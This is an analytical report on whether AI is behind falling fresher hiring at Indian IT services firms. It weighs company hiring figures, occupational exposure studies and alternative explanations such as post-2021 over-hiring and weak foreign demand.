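The fullest attempt to apply the study to India is *AI and the vanishing first job*, a July opinion piece by Ravi Pokharna of the Pahle India Foundation (Pokharna 2026). Pokharna argues that India looks safe only because 43% of its workers are in agriculture. Educated young people have moved up through software, customer support and finance operations, and AI can now do much of the work in those fields. Pokharna expects few layoffs but "a structural decline in fresher hiring" ("fresher" is the Indian term for a new graduate hired into a first job).

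Pokharna reports the March study's two main results correctly, but describes the slowdown as measurable without mentioning that it was barely statistically significant. Pokharna also extends the American findings to India by reasoning, without Indian recruitment figures. The Indian statistics in the piece show that graduates were struggling anyway. Their unemployment rate is 11.2%, compared with 3.1% for all workers, and starting salaries in IT and outsourcing have stagnated for more than a decade.

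### Why Indian IT services need so many beginners

According to the newsletter of Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, Indian IT companies take work that costs $150 an hour in New York, give it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keep the difference. They grow by hiring more engineers. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and their rivals built an export industry of more than $250 billion this way.

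Indian IT services companies recruit graduates in bulk from engineering colleges, train them and bill clients for their time. According to The Hans India's editorial *Tepid campus hiring reflects changing contours of IT industry*, new graduates and staff with two or three years' experience make up most of a project team. This "pyramid" keeps costs down because starting pay is low. It also means that a graduate's first job is often routine coding, testing and support. The editorial attributes the fall in demand for engineering graduates to AI tools that now handle much of the basic support work.

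A simple example shows what is at stake for such a company. A client pays $30 an hour for each member of a ten-person team, made up of eight juniors who cost $6 an hour and two seniors who cost $20. The team brings in $300 an hour and costs $88. Then AI takes over half of the juniors' work, so the company needs only four of them:

| | Revenue per hour | Staff cost per hour | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
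| Before AI | $300 | $88 | $212 |
| With AI, client pays by the hour | $180 | $64 | $116 |
| With AI, client pays a fixed price | $300 | $64 | $236 |

The company loses money from AI under one contract and gains under the other, but it needs four fewer juniors in both cases.

Slower growth can have the same effect without any AI. A company with 200,000 employees that loses 13% of them a year and grows by 10% needs 46,000 recruits. If growth stops, it needs only 26,000, or 43% fewer. If it had hired ahead of demand, it may need hardly any recruits until it has absorbed the surplus. Indian recruitment figures therefore vary much more than the amount of work does, so a large fall is not in itself a sign of AI.

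### Fresher recruitment since the boom

Indian companies' financial years end in March, so FY22 ran from April 2021 to March 2022. The four largest IT companies hired more than 230,000 freshers that year and another 105,000 in the first half of FY23, according to the government page *IT company hiring in India up by 8.2%*, published by IndBiz.

Later recruitment differed from company to company. The figures come mainly from Rediff's *TCS Makes 25,000 Fresher Offers* (2026), Analytics India Magazine on TCS and Infosys, Business Today (2026) on Wipro, and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

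| | Boom | Afterwards | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 78,000 in FY22 | 42,000 in FY25, 44,000 in FY26 | 25,000 initial offers for FY27 |
| Infosys | Over 50,000 in FY23 | 11,900 in FY24 | About 20,000 planned for FY27 |
| Wipro | 14,000 in half of FY23 | 7,500 to 8,000 planned for FY26 | Break from campus visits in early 2026 |
| HCLTech | 18,000 in half of FY23 | 7,000 planned for FY25 | 7,192 in half of FY27 |

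TCS's hiring record is the hardest to attribute to AI. The company made 30,000 offers in FY20 and has hired at least 40,000 freshers in every year since, so its intake stayed above the pre-pandemic level for more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The first clear drop is in its initial offers for FY27, and chief executive K Krithivasan said more offers would follow if demand allowed. About 10,000 freshers joined between July and September, according to Business Standard's *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* (2026).

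TCS also shrank by more than 23,000 employees in FY26, according to Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu's IT Hiring Concerns*. It took on 44,000 trainees that year, so departures must have exceeded all other recruitment by about 67,000. Many of those who left were presumably experienced, which would be the reverse of the pattern in the American payroll records.

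Infosys's intake of new graduates fell by about three quarters between FY23 and FY24, when few companies could have used a language model to do junior engineers' work. It later partly recovered while the models were improving. Business Today (2026) reported in January that Infosys had hired 18,000 of the 20,000 new graduates it planned to take on in FY26.

HCLTech took on 1,056 freshers between April and June 2026 and 6,136 in the following three months. Much of the increase was probably seasonal, because the company had been visiting campuses since July. Its intake over the six months was 60% lower than in the same half of FY23.

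The recruitment firm Xpheno estimates that fresher hiring across the sector fell from 600,000 in FY22 to 120,000 in FY25. That 80% drop exaggerates the change from normal conditions, because FY22 was the best year on record for TCS and probably for many others. Outlook Business reports that companies were accused of delaying graduates' start dates after 2022, and that Wipro gave some recruits the option of joining sooner at lower pay.

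### Job openings and campus placements in 2026

At the start of June 2026, Xpheno counted 93,000 open technology jobs in India, the fewest in 28 months and 17% below a year earlier. Entry-level openings had fallen by 44% over the year and senior openings by 67% (Business Today, 2026). As with the American job advertisements, this does not suggest that AI is mainly replacing beginners. The job advertising site Indeed found that technology postings had risen by 8.2% over roughly the same year, so the two sources disagree even on whether openings rose or fell.

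The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering colleges, began their main recruitment season in December. *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (Business Standard, 2026) cites people involved in the recruitment, who said companies were offering fewer ordinary software jobs and more posts in AI, data engineering and risk analysis. One said that placing 100 students now takes 100 companies, up from 30 to 40. Newer IITs were having a harder time than older ones.

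Part of the fall in campus offers comes from a change in how companies recruit. Many now take students as interns and then make them offers before the recruitment season starts. IIT Kanpur reported 817 offers by the end of the first day, 313 of them through internships. Counts that include only offers made during campus visits therefore miss some of the hiring.

The IITs educate a small fraction of India's engineers, and graduates of other colleges appear to be faring worse. SightsIn Plus, a human resources magazine, puts the number of engineering graduates at 1.3 million a year. It cites a survey of 200 companies by the consultancy EY and an industry confederation in which entry-level hiring was down 20% to 25%. The Quint reports that placements at private engineering colleges have fallen 50% to 70%. Those colleges rely heavily on bulk recruitment by the big IT companies, so a cut in that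 recruitment would hurt them most, whatever the cause.

Deloitte India (2026) found that starting pay for engineers recruited on campus rose by about 6% a year from FY22 to FY26, but that average covers only graduates who received an offer.

### Indian occupations and AI exposure

The most detailed research on India comes from Ashoka University's Isaac Centre for Public Policy. For *India's Jobs in Transition*, Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used seven rounds of India's official labor force survey, from 2018–19 to 2025. The survey changed its occupation codes in 2021, so they built a conversion table between the old and new codes. They then ranked about 70 occupations by exposure to AI, using two measures. One is theoretical exposure (β), and the other is an older score by Edward Felten and co-authors of how well AI matches the abilities a job requires.

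Their outcome was the percentage of working-age Indians with a paid job outside farming in each occupation, leaving out the self-employed:

| Occupations | Change, ranked by Felten's score | Change, ranked by β |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Most exposed fifth | +0.6 | +0.6 |

*Percentage points of the working-age population, 2018–19 to 2025.*

Occupations between the 40th and 80th percentiles of exposure hardly grew. The number of software, database and network professionals rose by 2.4 million, and the number of business, finance and sales professionals by 2.7 million. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that greater exposure has not so far been associated with job losses.

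They also compared both scores with Claude usage from the Anthropic Economic Index. The correlation was 0.76 for Felten's score and 0.84 for β, so the occupations raters had judged exposed are largely those in which people use Claude. But they did not relate Claude usage to job growth, because the usage data are from 2026, after the period they studied. Their result therefore cannot confirm or contradict findings based on observed exposure.

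It is also weak evidence about freshers. More than half of the seven years, including the hiring boom, came before ChatGPT, and the figures cover workers aged 15 to 59. If an occupation had added 3 million people by 2022 and lost 600,000 beginners since, the table would show only the net gain of 2.4 million. Ahmed and colleagues did find that the occupations of people aged 24 to 35 are slightly more exposed than those of the working-age population, by 5% or 9% depending on the score.

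Both scores are also limited because they describe American jobs. An accounts clerk in Pune may do different tasks from one in Ohio, and India has no equivalent of the O*NET database. Ahmed and colleagues recommend a survey of what Indian workers do and how they use AI.

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, a July 2026 preprint, addresses the question about IT companies more directly. It covers 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY2010 to FY2025 and scores each firm's AI exposure by averaging β across its lines of business. After 2022, annual headcount growth fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the more exposed firms but stayed near 7.7% at the less exposed ones, which do engineering research for clients.

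Most of that apparent effect disappears in the full analysis. With controls for each firm and year, one standard deviation more exposure lowered staff growth by only 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With only the better-quality data, the estimated reduction was 3.9 points and statistically significant. Thirteen firms are too few to settle which estimate is right. The two kinds of firm also have different customers, so a fall in ordinary IT spending could produce the same gap.

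### Over-hiring, foreign demand and multinationals' own offices

The best evidence that something other than AI started the decline is its timing. ICRA, a credit rating agency, tracked the net change in staff at a sample of large IT companies:

| Quarter | Net change in staff |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | +124,498 |
| January–March 2022 | +85,820 |
| April–June 2022 | +59,704 |
| July–September 2022 | +34,713 |
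| October–December 2022 | −1,539 |
| April–June 2023 | −21,838 |
| July–September 2024 | +24,866 |

Net hiring had already fallen by 72% from its peak before ChatGPT was released. These companies added about 443,000 people in the 18 months to September 2022, then shed about 80,000 over the next seven quarters. Milind Lakkad, then head of personnel at TCS, told Outlook Business that the company had hired heavily in FY22 and FY23 and was still making use of those people. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How India's IT Hiring Engine is Holding Up*, Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital similarly described "painful corrections" after aggressive hiring.

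Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for 2026, because more than a tenth of staff leave each year and most of the surplus should have gone by then. Weak foreign demand may have replaced it as the main cause. Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* reports that American and European clients are cutting optional spending. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects little growth in revenue or staff this year or next. Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, also cites uncertainty about the American H-1B visa, which Indian companies use to send engineers to clients.

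However, Zerodha notes that new contracts largely held up in FY26, the year company heads publicly gave up on growing by adding staff. If companies are still winning work but need fewer people to do it, AI becomes a more plausible cause. Careernet, another recruitment firm, puts campus hiring 30% to 35% below its historical level. It attributes the fall to economic uncertainty, the automation of routine tasks and a return to normal after 2021 and 2022, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

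Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, sees the rising cost of AI and data centers as one reason for weaker hiring, Entrepreneur India reports. If he is right, AI would reduce graduate hiring by using up companies' budgets, even if it did none of the graduates' work.

Higher US interest rates could have reduced junior hiring in both countries, because American companies are major customers of Indian IT services, so similar falls in both are not independent evidence of an effect of AI. Work may also move between the two countries. If a bank in New York closes an analyst post and opens one at its own office in Hyderabad, job starts fall in America and rise in India.

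Job openings at these offices, which Indians call global capability centres, were 31% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, although they made up only 18% of the total. IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* reports that the five largest companies lost more than 7,000 staff in FY26, while the industry association Nasscom counted about 135,000 net new jobs across the sector. The best-documented employers may not be representative, as with ADP's clients in America. But Nasscom's total doesn't show how many of the new jobs went to freshers.

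Headcount at the large companies has since recovered a little. The top five IT firms added 16,055 employees in the first half of FY27, but experts did not take this as a sign of steady demand (Das, 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*).

IANS's *Fresher hiring intent rises to 75 pc, AI skills gain prominence* (2026) reports that 75% of employers surveyed in August by the training company TeamLease EdTech intended to hire freshers in the second half of 2026, up from 73% in the first. Among IT employers, the share fell from 81% to 76%. These percentages measure how many employers plan to hire any freshers, so a company that cut its intake from 10,000 to 500 would still be counted.

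Many of these figures come from businesses with a commercial interest in what they show. Xpheno, Careernet and the TeamLease group earn money from recruitment, so they benefit from publicity and from employers' confidence. TeamLease EdTech also sells training, and its report recommends certificates in chip design, AI engineering and cloud security. Xpheno's low count of openings is somewhat more credible because it is not an obvious advertisement for the company's services.

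### The supply of experienced engineers

Rajesh Nambiar, the head of Nasscom, warned in November that graduates may find it harder to enter the tech industry as AI takes over basic programming and testing. His warning is reported in IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia article. Experts quoted in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) worry that companies that train few juniors now could run short of experienced engineers later.

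If half of each Infosys intake stays for five years, the freshers hired in FY23 will become about 25,000 engineers with five years' experience, and those hired in FY24 only about 6,000. One company could fill the gap by recruiting from its rivals, but not if they all cut back in the same years. The gap would appear whether AI or over-hiring caused the cuts. But it would do little harm if AI also reduced the need for experienced engineers.

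A white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras looks at how junior staff learn. Deshmukh (2026) summarizes it in Japanese in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, drawing on a report in The Hindu. Junior staff have traditionally developed judgment by resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing standard code. If AI does all this, they need another way to learn, such as supervising the AI and correcting its mistakes. The white paper does not settle whether companies will redesign junior jobs or simply hire fewer people. It also has little Indian data on pay, stress and careers.

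Some employers already want recruits with different skills. The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026) reports offers of up to 1.8 million rupees a year. The top offer is at least four times the usual starting salary that Pokharna gives, but HCLTech also continues to recruit in bulk. Phil Fersht, head of the analyst firm HFS Research, expects the staffing pyramid to flatten considerably over three to five years, with fewer general recruits and more graduates who know AI, data engineering or a client's industry. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, still wants freshers because they are often more comfortable with AI tools.

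Rediff's *Freshers Back in Demand At IT Majors* (2025) describes a change from "hire to train" to "train to hire." If graduates must have the skills before they are hired, colleges and families pay for training that employers used to provide. TeamLease EdTech wants colleges to build job skills into their degrees. Pokharna proposes that companies help design courses, give students live projects, and keep junior posts centered on judgment and client contact.

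Pokharna also wants the government to support first jobs through apprenticeships, tax credits or wage subsidies. Whether that would work depends on why companies are hiring less. If AI has made juniors' work worth less than it costs to train them, a subsidy could cover the difference. If foreign clients are ordering less work, a subsidy would pay companies to employ graduates whose hours they can't bill to anyone.
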